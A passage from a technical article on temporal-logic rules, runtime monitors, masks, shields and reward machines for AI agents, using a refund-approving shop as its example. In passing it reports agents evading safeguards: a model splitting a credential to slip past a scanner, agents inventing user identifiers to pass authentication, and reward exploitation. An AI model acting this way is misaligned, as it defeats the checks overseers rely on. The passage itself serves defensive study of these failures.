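Suppose the shop halves the violation rate after every 10,000 sessions, starting from 1 in 10,000. The rates then add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and the chance of never violating the rule is about e⁻², or 13.5%. If the rate in session i is instead 1/(10,000 × i), the sum is infinite and a violation is almost certain eventually. But the chance of a violation reaches 63% only after a number of sessions with more than 4,300 digits, so the result in the limit can be irrelevant to any real shop.

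The shop has to name a period to have a target that someone can check. If it has 365,000 sessions a year and accepts a 1% chance of any violation in that year, the rate per session must be at most about 1 in 36 million. A monitor that blocks unapproved refunds can reduce the rate far more than better behaviour by the agent would, but the monitor's own failure rate remains, and it is also unlikely to be zero.

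A longer deployment gives the agent more chances to satisfy a rule that requires something to happen. Suppose that, at every step after a refund, the agent has the same positive and independent chance of sending the missing receipt. Then every refund gets its receipt with probability 1, so the deployment complies with rule B. Adding a deadline of k steps makes the rule easier to monitor but much harder to satisfy over an endless deployment. If the agent pays infinitely many refunds, each with a positive chance of a wait longer than k steps, it will almost certainly miss the deadline at some point.

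### Where independence fails

The sessions of a deployment usually run the same model with the same instructions, so they share the same flaws. Suppose one release in a hundred has a flaw that causes a violation in 1% of its sessions, and the other releases never violate the rule. Averaged over releases, the rate is again 1 in 10,000 per session. But the chance of at least one violation in 10,000 sessions of a single release is about 1%, not 63%. If that release has the flaw, the shop should expect about 100 violations.

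In general, the long-run risk depends on the chance of a violation in the next session given that all earlier sessions complied. If this chance stays above some positive constant, a violation is still almost certain in the limit. In the example of the flawed release, it falls towards zero because each compliant session is evidence that the release has no flaw.

The violation rate can also rise, because an agent that keeps notes about blocked attempts may find a way around the block in a later session, and a customer who discovers a loophole may tell others. Rule C makes sessions dependent by definition, since whether a refund violates it depends on refunds in earlier sessions. Repairing the agent after a violation lowers the later rate but doesn't affect the chance of the first violation.

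Attempts within a long session can depend on each other too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a scanner that blocked an internal model from using a login credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them where the scanner could not recognize it. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It published no detection rates, and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour.

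### Monitors that start late and logs with gaps

A deployment can also run longer than its records cover. If the shop attaches a monitor in the second year or loses a month of logs, the monitor has no record of what happened before its first observed step. Treating the past as endless doesn't show whether anyone approved a refund. O approve usually starts as false, so the monitor would report a violation for a refund that someone approved before the monitor was running.

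A third truth value, "unknown", avoids this guess. Wang, Ayoub and colleagues use it in *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty* for medical device recorders that save snapshots at regular intervals and lose part of the order of events in between. A formula is true if it holds for every order consistent with the recording, false if it fails for every such order, and unknown otherwise. A shop has the same problem if its log records only whole seconds. If an approval and a refund share a second, the log doesn't show which came first.

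Their method assumes that the monitor knows the initial state, but one can extend it to a late start by setting every remembered value to "unknown". "Or" is then true if either part is true, "and" is false if either part is false, and the negation of "unknown" is "unknown". With these tables, the usual step-by-step rules for past operators show when each value becomes known, provided that the monitor can observe p and q:

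| Formula | When its value becomes known |
|---|---|
| Y p | at the second observed step |
| O p | at the first p, where it becomes true for good |
| H p | at the first step without p, where it becomes false for good |
| p S q | at the first q (true) or the first step with neither p nor q (false) |

The difference between O and S matters when writing rules. In the next table, a monitor starts midway through a deployment and checks rules A and D.

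| Observed step | Event | O approve | refund → O approve (rule A) | ¬logout S login | lookup → (¬logout S login) (rule D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund | unknown | unknown | unknown | true |
| 2 | lookup | unknown | true | unknown | unknown |
| 3 | logout | unknown | true | false | true |
| 4 | lookup | unknown | true | false | false |
| 5 | approve | true | true | false | true |
| 6 | refund | true | true | false | true |

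The logout at step 3 shows that the agent is not logged in, so the monitor correctly reports the lookup at step 4. But the monitor can never report a violation of rule A, because an approval might have come before the first step it observed.

The stricter rule, which requires a new approval for each refund, doesn't have this weakness. Its formula contains ¬refund S approve, whose value becomes known at the first observed refund or approval. The value of an operator limited to one session becomes known again at the next restart. A rule writer who expects gaps in the log can therefore prefer rules in which some recurring event makes earlier events irrelevant.

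For rule C, the monitor has a lower bound on the number of refunds to each customer. A fourth observed refund to the same customer is a violation whatever happened earlier, but the monitor returns "unknown" for each of the first three.

After a gap in the log, a monitor can keep some of its values. If O approve was true before the gap, it is still true, and if H comply was false, it is still false. The monitor has to reset O approve to "unknown" if it was false and H comply to "unknown" if it was true, along with all values of Y and S.

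Calculating with three values can give "unknown" even when the answer is determined. For example, O approve ∨ ¬O approve is true for every possible past, but if O approve is unknown, the tables give "unknown" for the whole formula. A more exact monitor would start one copy of itself for each possible content of its memory and report a value only when all copies agree. With n remembered bits, this takes up to 2ⁿ copies, which is practical for short rules.

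The shop also has to decide how to handle an unknown value. When the agent proposes a refund, the monitor can treat "unknown" as "false" and require a new approval. In an audit, the shop should list unknown cases separately. Otherwise, it would blame the agent for a missing log.

### Several agents without a shared log

Even a complete record may not put all events in a single order. If several agents work at the same time and exchange messages, one may have acted before another without the other knowing. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) defines past operators for this situation.

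Each agent's events are totally ordered, and sending a message comes before receiving it. One event is in the causal past of another if a chain of these steps leads from the first to the second. Two events may have no chain between them in either direction, so the linearity axioms for a single trace no longer apply.

Causal Past Logic keeps Y and S but evaluates them along one agent's own line of events. It adds an operator @B(φ), which is true if φ holds at the latest event of agent B that the current agent could know about. Suppose one of the shop's agents pays refunds and another, the approver, issues and withdraws approvals. The condition for paying a refund could be

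@approver(¬withdraw S approve)

This means that, as far as the paying agent can know, the approver has issued an approval and hasn't withdrawn it since.

Bollig's example is a software team in which one agent runs tests and another, the committer, merges changes into the program. The committer learns that a change has passed its tests. A later test fails, but the message about the failure is still on its way when the committer decides. The condition is true at that moment, so the committer merges the change. A monitor that read all events from a single log, sorted by sending time, would have blocked the merge because of a failure the committer did not yet know about.

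The right verdict depends on the rule's purpose. The causal version suits a rule meant to judge whether the committer acted properly on what it knew. It is too weak if the team wants no merge after any failed test. In that case the agents need a stronger arrangement. For example, the testing agent could promise to run no further tests until the committer has decided.

The example also needs a check that the test result is for the version waiting to be merged. Without it, the rule could allow merging a program that has changed since the test. For the shop, the check would be that the customer and amount in the approval match those in the proposed refund.

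Negating an @approver condition is risky. If the paying agent has never heard from the approver, @approver(φ) is false for every φ, so ¬@approver(O withdraw), meant as "no withdrawal", is true even though the agent has no information. A permission should require positive evidence here, just as it should when the record is clean at the first step of an episode.

To evaluate these formulas without a central log, each agent keeps a table of the latest truth values it knows for every other agent, with a count of how many of that agent's events those values reflect. It attaches the table to every message it sends. The recipient copies an entry only if the attached count is higher than its own, so an old message that arrives late can't overwrite newer information. Bollig proves that each agent always computes the value that the definition gives, and he checked the core of the proof in the proof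 assistant Lean.

The calculation is fast, but the tables take up space in messages. In Bollig's measurements, the merge condition took at most 0.07 milliseconds per event, excluding the time to encode and send messages, and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate test with a fixed formula, going from 2 to 32 agents raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes. The method relies on every message carrying a table, so information that reaches an agent by another route, such as an ordinary email, doesn't count as part of its causal past.

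Writing such rules requires attention to which agent's history an operator covers. Bollig asked a coding agent, Codex with the model GPT-6 Astra, to write two small workflows from short descriptions, with three attempts at each. All six final versions passed his tests, but in one attempt Codex first placed "since" outside the @ operator, so the formula followed the deciding agent's history instead of the remote agent's. Codex's own tests exposed the mistake. In the shop's rule, the same mistake would give (¬@approver(withdraw)) S @approver(approve). If the approver issues an approval, withdraws it and then records some other event before its next message, the paying agent never sees the withdrawal as the latest event. If the paying agent learned of the approval earlier, this version still permits the refund, while the correct one forbids it.

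## Train an agent under a temporal rule

A monitor can block unapproved refunds, but an agent trained without rule A will keep proposing them. The shop can also apply the rule during training. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't accommodate such a rule because it assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision, while rule A depends on whether an approval came earlier.

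### One bit that the state lacks

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards do not depend on how the agent reached the current state. A policy specifies an action in each state, and the agent learns by searching for the policy with the highest expected reward.

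Suppose each episode concerns one refund request, which stays in the state "open" until the agent pays. The agent has two actions:

- "Approve" obtains an approval, costs 1 point and leaves the request open.
- "Refund" earns 10 points and ends the episode, but costs a penalty of 16 points if no approval came earlier.

The same refund in the same state is therefore worth 10 points or −6, depending on the past. A policy that sees only "open" can't tell the two cases apart. If it always refunds, it gets −6, and if it always approves, it never finishes. The best it can do is choose at random. If it refunds with probability r at each step, its expected total is

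10 − 16r − (1 − r)/r

because the first action is an unapproved refund with probability r, and the agent makes (1 − r)/r approvals on average. The maximum is 3 points, at r = 1/4, and this policy breaks rule A in a quarter of all episodes.

The missing information is the one bit that the monitor stores for O approve. With this bit in the state, each action has a definite value, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards:

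| State | Value of "approve" | Value of "refund" |
|---|---|---|
| open, no approval yet | 9 | −6 |
| open, approved | 9 | 10 |

The best policy now approves once and then refunds. It earns 9 points and never breaks the rule.

The general construction is the product of the environment and the monitor, in which each state pairs an environment state with a monitor state. After each action, the environment changes state according to transition probabilities the agent doesn't know, and the monitor updates its state by fixed rules. The product is also a Markov decision process, so standard learning algorithms work on it.

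Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove used temporal logic in 1996 to specify rewards that depend on history. Later work often uses reward machines. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines these as finite-state machines that read the trace and use their current state to determine the reward for each transition. The machine for the example has two states, "no approval yet" and "approved", and subtracts 16 points for a refund only in the first.

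### Reset the monitor with the environment

Training software must reset both the environment and the monitor after each episode. In the construction by Alur and colleagues, a single reset function does both. If a programmer forgets to reset the monitor, its bit stays true after the first approval, and every later episode starts in "open, approved". The best action there is an immediate refund, which earns 10 points instead of 9, so the agent's average reward rises and the monitor reports no violation. When the shop deploys the agent with a correct monitor, the agent starts in "open, no approval yet", a state it saw only early in training and may have learned little about.

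A monitor for H(refund → O approve) fails in the opposite way. Its value stays false after a violation, so unless it is reset between episodes, one unapproved refund in the first episode would make every later episode count as a violation.

Rules that apply across sessions need a different training setup. If the monitor for rule C starts every training episode at zero, and each episode contains one request, the agent never encounters a customer who has already received three refunds. The shop can avoid this by starting episodes with counts taken from its real logs.

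### Rewards and penalties for compliance

Penalties require no model of the environment, but they don't prevent violations during training, because the agent discovers the penalty by breaking the rule. After training, even a perfect learner complies only if the penalty outweighs the gain from a violation. In the example, the agent loses 1 point by getting approval, so any penalty above 1 is enough. If the approver can refuse, the penalty has to exceed 10, because after a refusal the agent can earn 10 points by paying anyway and nothing by complying.

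An agent that learns from rewards can break a rule many times. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that serves four guests on a five-by-five grid. The robot must not give alcohol to children or serve anyone a second drink or snack. One version received extra rewards that depended on compliance and committed a median of 164.5 violations. A second version could choose only permitted actions, so it committed none. It also learned to serve all the guests sooner.

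Some agents learn only from recorded runs, so they can't discover a penalty by trial and error. For this case, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, proposed a different kind of penalty in July 2026. Their agent is a neural network that predicts the next part of a run. During training, the network generates sample runs, and a differentiable version of the rule's automaton estimates how likely they are to comply. The training objective combines this estimate with the usual prediction error:

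loss = α × (loss for breaking the rule) + (1 − α) × (prediction error)

The method works for any LTLf rule, including rule B, and needs no model of the environment. It raises the chance of compliance but doesn't guarantee it. Ansarifard and colleagues report that, in navigation tasks, networks trained with the rule complied better than the same networks trained without it, and earned competitive rewards. They mark the end of every recorded run with a special symbol that both the network and the automaton use to identify the last step.

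### Masks written as conditions on the past

A mask removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. In the method by Varricchione and colleagues, each action has a pure-past formula, and the agent may choose it only if the formula is true of the history so far. For rule A, the formula for "refund" is O approve. If the shop wants a new approval for each refund, the formula is ¬refund S approve. The full rule had a Y in front of this condition to exclude the refund itself. The mask doesn't need the Y because it checks the condition before the refund happens.

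The mask applies during and after training. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in the product of environment and mask is optimal among all policies that comply with the mask. The agent therefore loses only the reward it could not earn while following the rule. The product adds at most one bit to the state for each subformula.

The learning algorithm must also account for the mask. Many algorithms update an action's value using the highest action value in the next state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that uses only the actions permitted in that state. Without this change, the algorithm could base the value of a lookup made before any approval on the refund that the mask forbids in the next state. If the initial estimate of that refund's value is too high, it stays too high because the agent can never try the refund there.

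For the same reason, the shop can't safely remove the mask after training. Suppose all estimates start at zero and every permitted action turns out to have a negative value. The forbidden action keeps its initial estimate of zero, so without the mask it would be the agent's highest-rated action.

A mask can also compensate for a badly chosen reward. In another experiment by Varricchione and colleagues, a boat was supposed to sail clockwise laps but earned points whenever it entered a checkpoint in the clockwise direction. Without a mask, the agent moved back and forth over a single checkpoint. The mask allowed each direction only after certain checkpoints, so the agent had to continue around the track, and it learned to complete laps. Both experiments used small grids, so they are limited evidence of how well masks work in larger environments.

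### Shields computed from a game

A mask enforces only what its formulas state, and it may permit an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. A shield avoids this by looking ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) introduced the method and illustrates it with a hot-water tank. The tank must never be empty or reach 100 litres, and the agent must leave the valve in each new position for at least three seconds. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open.

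Suppose the agent opens the valve at 94 litres. That level is still legal, but three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100 litres, and the agent can't close the valve sooner without breaking the other rule. Opening the valve is therefore safe only up to 93 litres.

A program finds such limits by treating the rule as a game between the agent and its environment. It first translates the rule into an automaton and combines this with a simplified model of the environment, which specifies what can happen after each action but not how likely it is. The program then finds all states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, even if every action has the worst possible outcome. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent in these states whatever the environment does.

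With a mask, the rule writer has to work out the limits by hand. Varricchione and colleagues allow "open" only at 93 litres or below and "close" only at 4 litres or above, and they require the valve to stay in one position for three seconds before it changes. If the agent has to choose "open" or "close" every second, these formulas can leave it with no permitted action. For example, it may open the valve at 93 litres, and the level may reach 95 a second later. "Open" is then forbidden because the level is above 93, and "close" is forbidden because the valve has just opened. The mask needs a separate, higher limit for leaving the valve open. The guarantee for masks assumes that some action is always permitted, so the rule writer has to check that this is true.

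Computing a shield takes more computation than computing a mask, and the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of a rule written with future operators. Varricchione and colleagues prove that a mask can impose the same restrictions as any shield if the mask's formulas can refer to the state of the shield's environment model. For rule A, a mask and a shield permit the same actions, because only paying the refund can break the rule and the agent can always decline to pay it.

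| Method | During training | After training | Knowledge of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and penalties | no guarantee | an optimal policy complies if compliance is possible and the penalty is large enough, but the agent may not have found one | none |
| Pure-past mask | every action meets its condition, provided that some action is always permitted | the same while the mask stays in place | no transition model, but the writer has to know which conditions are sufficient |
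| Shield | no violation if the model is correct | the same while the shield stays in place | a model of what can follow each action |

In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. The need for a model is a greater obstacle for the shop, because nobody has a complete list of what customers and outside software might do.

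Assumptions about the environment can also create a loophole. Camacho and colleagues warn that a strategy can satisfy a rule like "if the environment behaves as assumed, then the agent achieves its goal" by making the assumption false. For example, if the shop rewards the agent whenever a contract ends as IDLE, the agent may learn to overload the approval service so that the assumption fails.

### What finite training can guarantee

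The agent can tell from the log alone whether a refund would break rule A. For many other rules, it has to learn from experience which actions lead to a violation. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a very small decision process to show why no finite amount of experience may be enough.

In a version for the shop, the agent has an unresolved case and two channels for forwarding it. Each attempt on the good channel reaches a human with probability p, and each attempt on the bad channel leaks the customer's data with the same probability. Both outcomes are permanent. If neither happens, the agent tries again. The agent doesn't know which channel is which.

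The rule is G ¬leak. An agent that always uses the good channel complies with probability 1. An agent that always uses the bad one eventually leaks the data with probability 1, however small p is. Until the agent has seen one of the two outcomes, the channels look identical. After N attempts in training, it has seen neither with probability (1 − p)ᴺ and has to guess, so it ends up with the wrong channel with probability ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping this at or below δ requires

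N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 10%, the number of attempts grows as follows:

| p | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

No number of attempts is enough for every p, and the agent doesn't know p. The same argument applies to the rule F human, "the case eventually reaches a human".

The guarantee that fails here is called "probably approximately correct". It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of compliance is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on δ, ε and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL rule has such a guarantee for all environments if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a trace complies. This remains true even if the learner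 may try any action in any state without first having to reach that state. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such guarantee exists for safety rules or for rules that require reaching a goal.

Despite this result, a mask for rule A guarantees compliance without any learning, because the agent controls its own refunds and the monitor tracks whether an approval has come. The result does apply to a rule like G ¬leak if nobody can say in advance which actions may cause a leak.

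Yang and colleagues also describe several ways to escape the result:

- The rule can cover a fixed number of steps, such as "no leak in the first 1,000 steps". A sufficiently small p then hardly matters, because even the bad channel probably won't leak within that time.
- The shop may know a lower limit for the probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, 1,609 attempts are enough in the example.
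- The algorithm can report the error bound it has achieved so far, though that bound may be too weak to be useful.
- The shop can replace the rule with a related objective that is easier to learn, such as a discounted reward.

Discounting can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a leak carries a penalty of 1 point, and each step of delay multiplies the penalty by 0.99. Method 1 leaks the data at the first step with probability 10% and never afterwards. Method 2 leaks the data with probability 0.1% at every step until a leak occurs. The expected discounted penalty is 0.1 for method 1 and about 0.091 for method 2, so the agent chooses method 2, even though it will certainly leak the data eventually. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine can make the policies most likely to comply with a safety rule optimal in every environment, because the probability of a violation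 at each step can always be small enough that violations fall in the heavily discounted future.

Average reward per step doesn't have this problem for safety rules. If the machine gives 1 point per step until the first violation and nothing afterwards, the long-run average is the probability of never violating the rule, which is 0.9 for method 1 and 0 for method 2. The agent is optimizing that probability, though it still can't have a finite-sample guarantee.

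For a rule such as GF report, maximizing average reward can favor a policy that may break the rule. Suppose each report earns 1 point. An agent that reports every 1,000 steps complies, but its average is only 0.001 per step. Another policy has a 50% chance of getting stuck and never reporting, but otherwise reports at every step, so its expected average is 0.5. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only the propositions in the rule avoids this problem in every environment.

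### Learning without resets

The methods above all allow the agent to start again after a mistake. In a continuing task, the agent learns over a single uninterrupted run, as a deployed agent would if it kept learning from its own work. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), Kazemi, Perez and colleagues present a method for such tasks, developed from their 2022 work.

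Their algorithm keeps an estimate of the average reward and compares each reward with it. After each step, it corrects the value of the last action in proportion to

reward − estimated average + best value in the next state − value of the last action

The estimate converges to the best possible average under certain conditions, most importantly that the decision process is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. If an action could trap the agent forever, a learner without resets might try it once and never get to try anything else.

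Adding a monitor can destroy this property. Once the automaton for rule A enters "approved" or "broken", it stays in that state. Even if the shop's environment is communicating, the agent can therefore never return to "waiting" after the first approval or the first unapproved refund.

Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict their method to absolute liveness properties. A trace that satisfies such a property still satisfies it when any finite prefix is added before it. In other words, a satisfiable LTL formula φ is an absolute liveness property if it is equivalent to F φ.

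| Rule | Absolute liveness | Effect of adding a beginning |
|---|---|---|
| GF report | yes | there are still infinitely many reports |
| FG encrypted | yes | the data still stay encrypted from some step on |
| F handover | yes | the handover still happens |
| Rule B: G(refund → F receipt) | no | a refund placed before a trace without receipts never gets one |
| Rule A: ¬refund W approve | no | an unapproved refund placed first breaks the rule |

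Rule B is a liveness property but not an absolute one, because the steps after the added beginning don't have to contain a receipt.

If a trace satisfies an absolute property from some point on, the whole trace satisfies it. The agent's earlier mistakes then no longer matter, so a program can return the monitor to its starting state without resetting the environment. Kazemi and colleagues construct reward machines that keep the product communicating, and prove that the algorithm then converges to an optimal policy. In a communicating environment, the best achievable probability of satisfying an absolute liveness property is either 0 or 1, so the agent never has to choose between steady, rare reports and a 50% chance of getting stuck.

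The method can also maximize a second reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the property. For example, the shop could require that reports keep coming and then maximize income. In the published experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies in continuing tasks, including some where earlier methods failed because their product was not communicating. Learning is guaranteed to converge only in the limit, so this doesn't contradict the result about finite samples.

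A safety rule qualifies only if every trace satisfies it, because putting a bad prefix in front of a compliant trace always breaks the rule. Replacing a rule φ with F φ doesn't help. For rule A, F(¬refund W approve) holds on every trace that contains an approval, no matter how many unapproved refunds came first.

Rewards for never breaking a rule also help little here. If the machine gives 1 point per step until the first violation, it gives nothing afterwards, whatever the agent does. An agent that explores will probably break the rule early and then learn nothing more from these rewards. The shop could instead subtract points for each unapproved refund, using refund → O approve without an H in front. This penalty teaches the agent to break the rule less often, but no longer treats the first violation as final.

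If even one violation is unacceptable, the shop needs a mask or shield from the first step, or it has to train the agent in a simulation where violations do no harm. If the agent trains without resets, a mask can still interfere with learning. Under rule A, the approval bit stays true after the first approval, so the agent can never return to the states without approval. If each refund requires a new approval, every refund sets the bit back to false, and the agent can keep practising both with and without approval.

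## Check the rules on language-model agents

A shop's rules usually start as paragraphs in a staff manual, and someone has to translate them into formulas before a mask or monitor can apply them. Language models now do part of this translation, and several groups have tested such rules on language-model agents.

### From a manual to a formula

MENTOR, the monitor that blocks "done" while an obligation is open, gets its formulas from a loop of three language-model agents. Anand and colleagues describe these steps:

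1. A translator reads the manual and the list of tools. It writes temporal formulas for the order of calls and separate constraints for their arguments.
2. An evaluator reads the manual, invents test traces and labels each one as compliant or non-compliant.
3. An ordinary program evaluates the formulas on the traces and lists every disagreement with the labels.
4. The translator revises the formulas or contests a label by pointing to the manual. An orchestrator settles the disputes that remain.

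The loop ends when formulas and labels agree on all traces, or after a fixed number of rounds. Agreement means the formulas match the evaluator's reading of the manual on the traces the evaluator thought of. Anand and colleagues call this "some evidence of consistency" and say it does not prove the formulas capture every requirement.

Suppose the manual says "every refund needs an approval", and the shop means a new approval for each refund. The translator writes G(refund → O approve), which lets one approval cover all later refunds. If no test trace contains two refunds, the loop ends with the weaker rule. The trace "approve, refund, refund" can expose the mistake only if the evaluator labels it non-compliant. An evaluator that interprets the ambiguous sentence the same way as the translator will label the trace compliant.

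Testing more traces reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. For any finite set of tests, someone could add a clause to the correct formula that matters only on longer traces, and the resulting wrong formula would still pass. The shop should therefore have someone who knows the rule's purpose label some of the traces, including the boundary traces and a trace with one event too many.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) instead ends the process with human review. After a language model drafts the rules, the team inspects them, adds missing ones and goes through the policy clause by clause. Every clause about a call that changes data must have at least one formula if the record of tool calls is enough to check the clause. This can reveal a clause that the model overlooked. But it relies on people reading formulas correctly, and the surveys by Greenman and others found that even researchers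 often misread them.

### How often translations are correct

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that writing the specification is the bottleneck. Its main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. The figure is correct, but it doesn't concern temporal logic.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a notation for a starting situation and a goal. The problems involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. GPT-4o got 24.8% right with no examples to follow. The best result of any model tested was 34.2%, from Gemma 2 27B after training on the task. Many errors were specific to PDDL. The models added object types that the given problems did not use, probably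 because published versions of these problems often include them.

Accuracy is also low in direct tests of translation into temporal logic. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) compares a specialized translator with general models, and *LTLGuard* (2026) adds grammar checks and relevant examples to small models. Both count a formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the expected one.

| Study | Translator | Well-formed | Correct meaning |
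|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | GPT-4o, five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| | the specialized translator | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-7B alone | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| | Mistral-7B with all aids | 92.8% | 38.5% |

Mistral-7B reached 40.0% with a different combination of aids. The two studies used different test sentences, so the table doesn't show that either system is better.

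Automatic sanity checks catch few of the wrong formulas. Of the specialized translator's outputs, 86.2% were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% were correct. So at most a third of the formulas that passed were correct. On the planning benchmark, which has the same gap, 94.4% of GPT-4o's outputs described a solvable problem. Rule B without its G would also pass as satisfiable and non-trivial.

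*GinSign* (2025) separates arranging the operators correctly from tying each proposition to the right element of the system. Two earlier translators arranged the operators correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. One of them, Lang2LTL, also attempts the second part. When both parts had to be correct, its accuracy fell to 73.6% for traffic lights, 59.0% for search and rescue and 38.8% for a warehouse. For the shop, G(refund → O approve) may have the right form while "approve" refers to the tool that requests an approval. The rule would then permit a refund as soon as the agent had asked for approval.

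The same two translators reached only 2.1% and 6.8% accuracy in the test by *NeuroNL2LTL*, so a published accuracy means little without its test set. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies compliant and violating traces with each sentence, so readers can test what a translated formula accepts. It also reports that accuracy drops severely when translators have to identify the propositions themselves.

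The general models in the table are at least two years old, and current ones probably do better. Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can translate prose into the rules of their monitor, Agent-C. GPT-6 Astra also eventually succeeded in Bollig's small trial. The shop still can't tell from these results how often a current model would mistranslate its manual.

### Replacing a forbidden call

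Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. Its rules use the predicates Before, After, Forall and Exists, and they can refer to a tool's output or to stored data, such as the owner of an order. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold, tests whether the trace would still follow the rules with the call added. If not, the model rewrites the call, with a penalty that makes the same mistake less likely. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to a single argument instead of restarting the call. Closed models don't expose all the probabilities this requires, so they have to rewrite the whole call.

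Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which simulated customers ask an online shop or an airline for help. They measured conformance, which is compliance with the rules on tool use, and utility, which is the share of tasks the agent completes successfully while following those rules.

| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
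| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

A conference abstract by Kamath and colleagues has the same conformance figures but lower utility, which rises from 66.1% to 69.3% and from 61.0% to 64.3%. Across the two versions, the utility gains range from 3.2 to 4.5 points. Open-weight models averaged 37.8% conformance on their own, 73.8% with a second language model as a judge, 82.3% with a rule-based guard called AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C.

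In Agent-C, a compliant trace must satisfy every rule at every step, so the end of a session is not treated specially. Rule A fits this definition, but Rule B does not, because the trace violates it between a refund and its receipt.

Surprisingly, Agent-C's stricter enforcement made agents more useful. A survey by Dantas and colleagues describes another study on τ-bench in which a monitor intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check, and others found different unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax" and note that the evidence comes from a single study. A likely reason the results differ is that Agent-C gets a permitted call in place of the forbidden one, so the agent can continue. But the two studies used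 different set-ups, so comparing them can't isolate this cause.

### Warnings, termination and advice

*AgentLTL* offers a cleaner comparison because it applies the same rules in three settings. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve procedure templates with branches, loops and lists. The tools had neutral names such as "tool_a" and did simple arithmetic, so an agent could not use general knowledge instead of following the procedure. A correct run took 2 to 50 tool calls.

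A program derived the rules from one correct run of each task. The rule language has G, F and the other usual operators for finite traces, and predicates for the order, arguments and number of calls. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies. "Eventually" rules count toward the score only after the run ends.

In the baseline, the agent ran freely. In "block-and-warn", the program stopped a violating call and issued a warning, but allowed the identical call if the agent repeated it. In "soft-block", the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Each model had 360 runs per setting.

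Block-and-warn improved compliance in five of the seven models, and the weakest models gained the most. Two strong models did slightly worse. The share of correct answers rose by 1.9 percentage points on average. Soft-block was the worst of the three settings for four models, because an agent whose run has ended can't correct its mistake. This is evidence against ending a customer's session after repeated violations if the monitor can block the individual calls.

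Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score as a reward to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short examples. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from a correct answer, and a quarter from closeness to the correct run. On held-out procedures, the share of correct answers rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. The gains extended to tool names that the model had not seen in training.

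The score has drawbacks as a safety measure. If rule A carries 2% of the weight, an agent that pays an unapproved refund can still score 98%. The rules also come from a single correct run, so an agent may lose points for doing two independent lookups in the opposite order.

MENTOR also advises the agent on its next call and can suggest corrected arguments. Its formulas use W, G and F over finite traces. MENTOR either gives the agent the advice as text or directly changes the probabilities of the model's next words. Anand and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks with eight domains, where it did better than unguarded agents and other guards. It also raised the compliance of small open-weight models above that of unguarded proprietary ones.

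Their work also showed that the scoring program for SOP-Bench, one of the benchmarks, accepted some incorrect runs because it did not check the relevant tool arguments. An agent could therefore call the right tools in the right order for the wrong customer and still get a good score.

### Verifying a plan before the first call

Soteria intervenes earlier. The agent first writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions, and a program verifies that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the policy.

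He and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that has to cancel a reservation. Its plan looks up the booking, checks that it is less than a day old and cancels it. The policy also requires a check that the customer has not already flown. With r for the reservation, this is a past condition like rule A:

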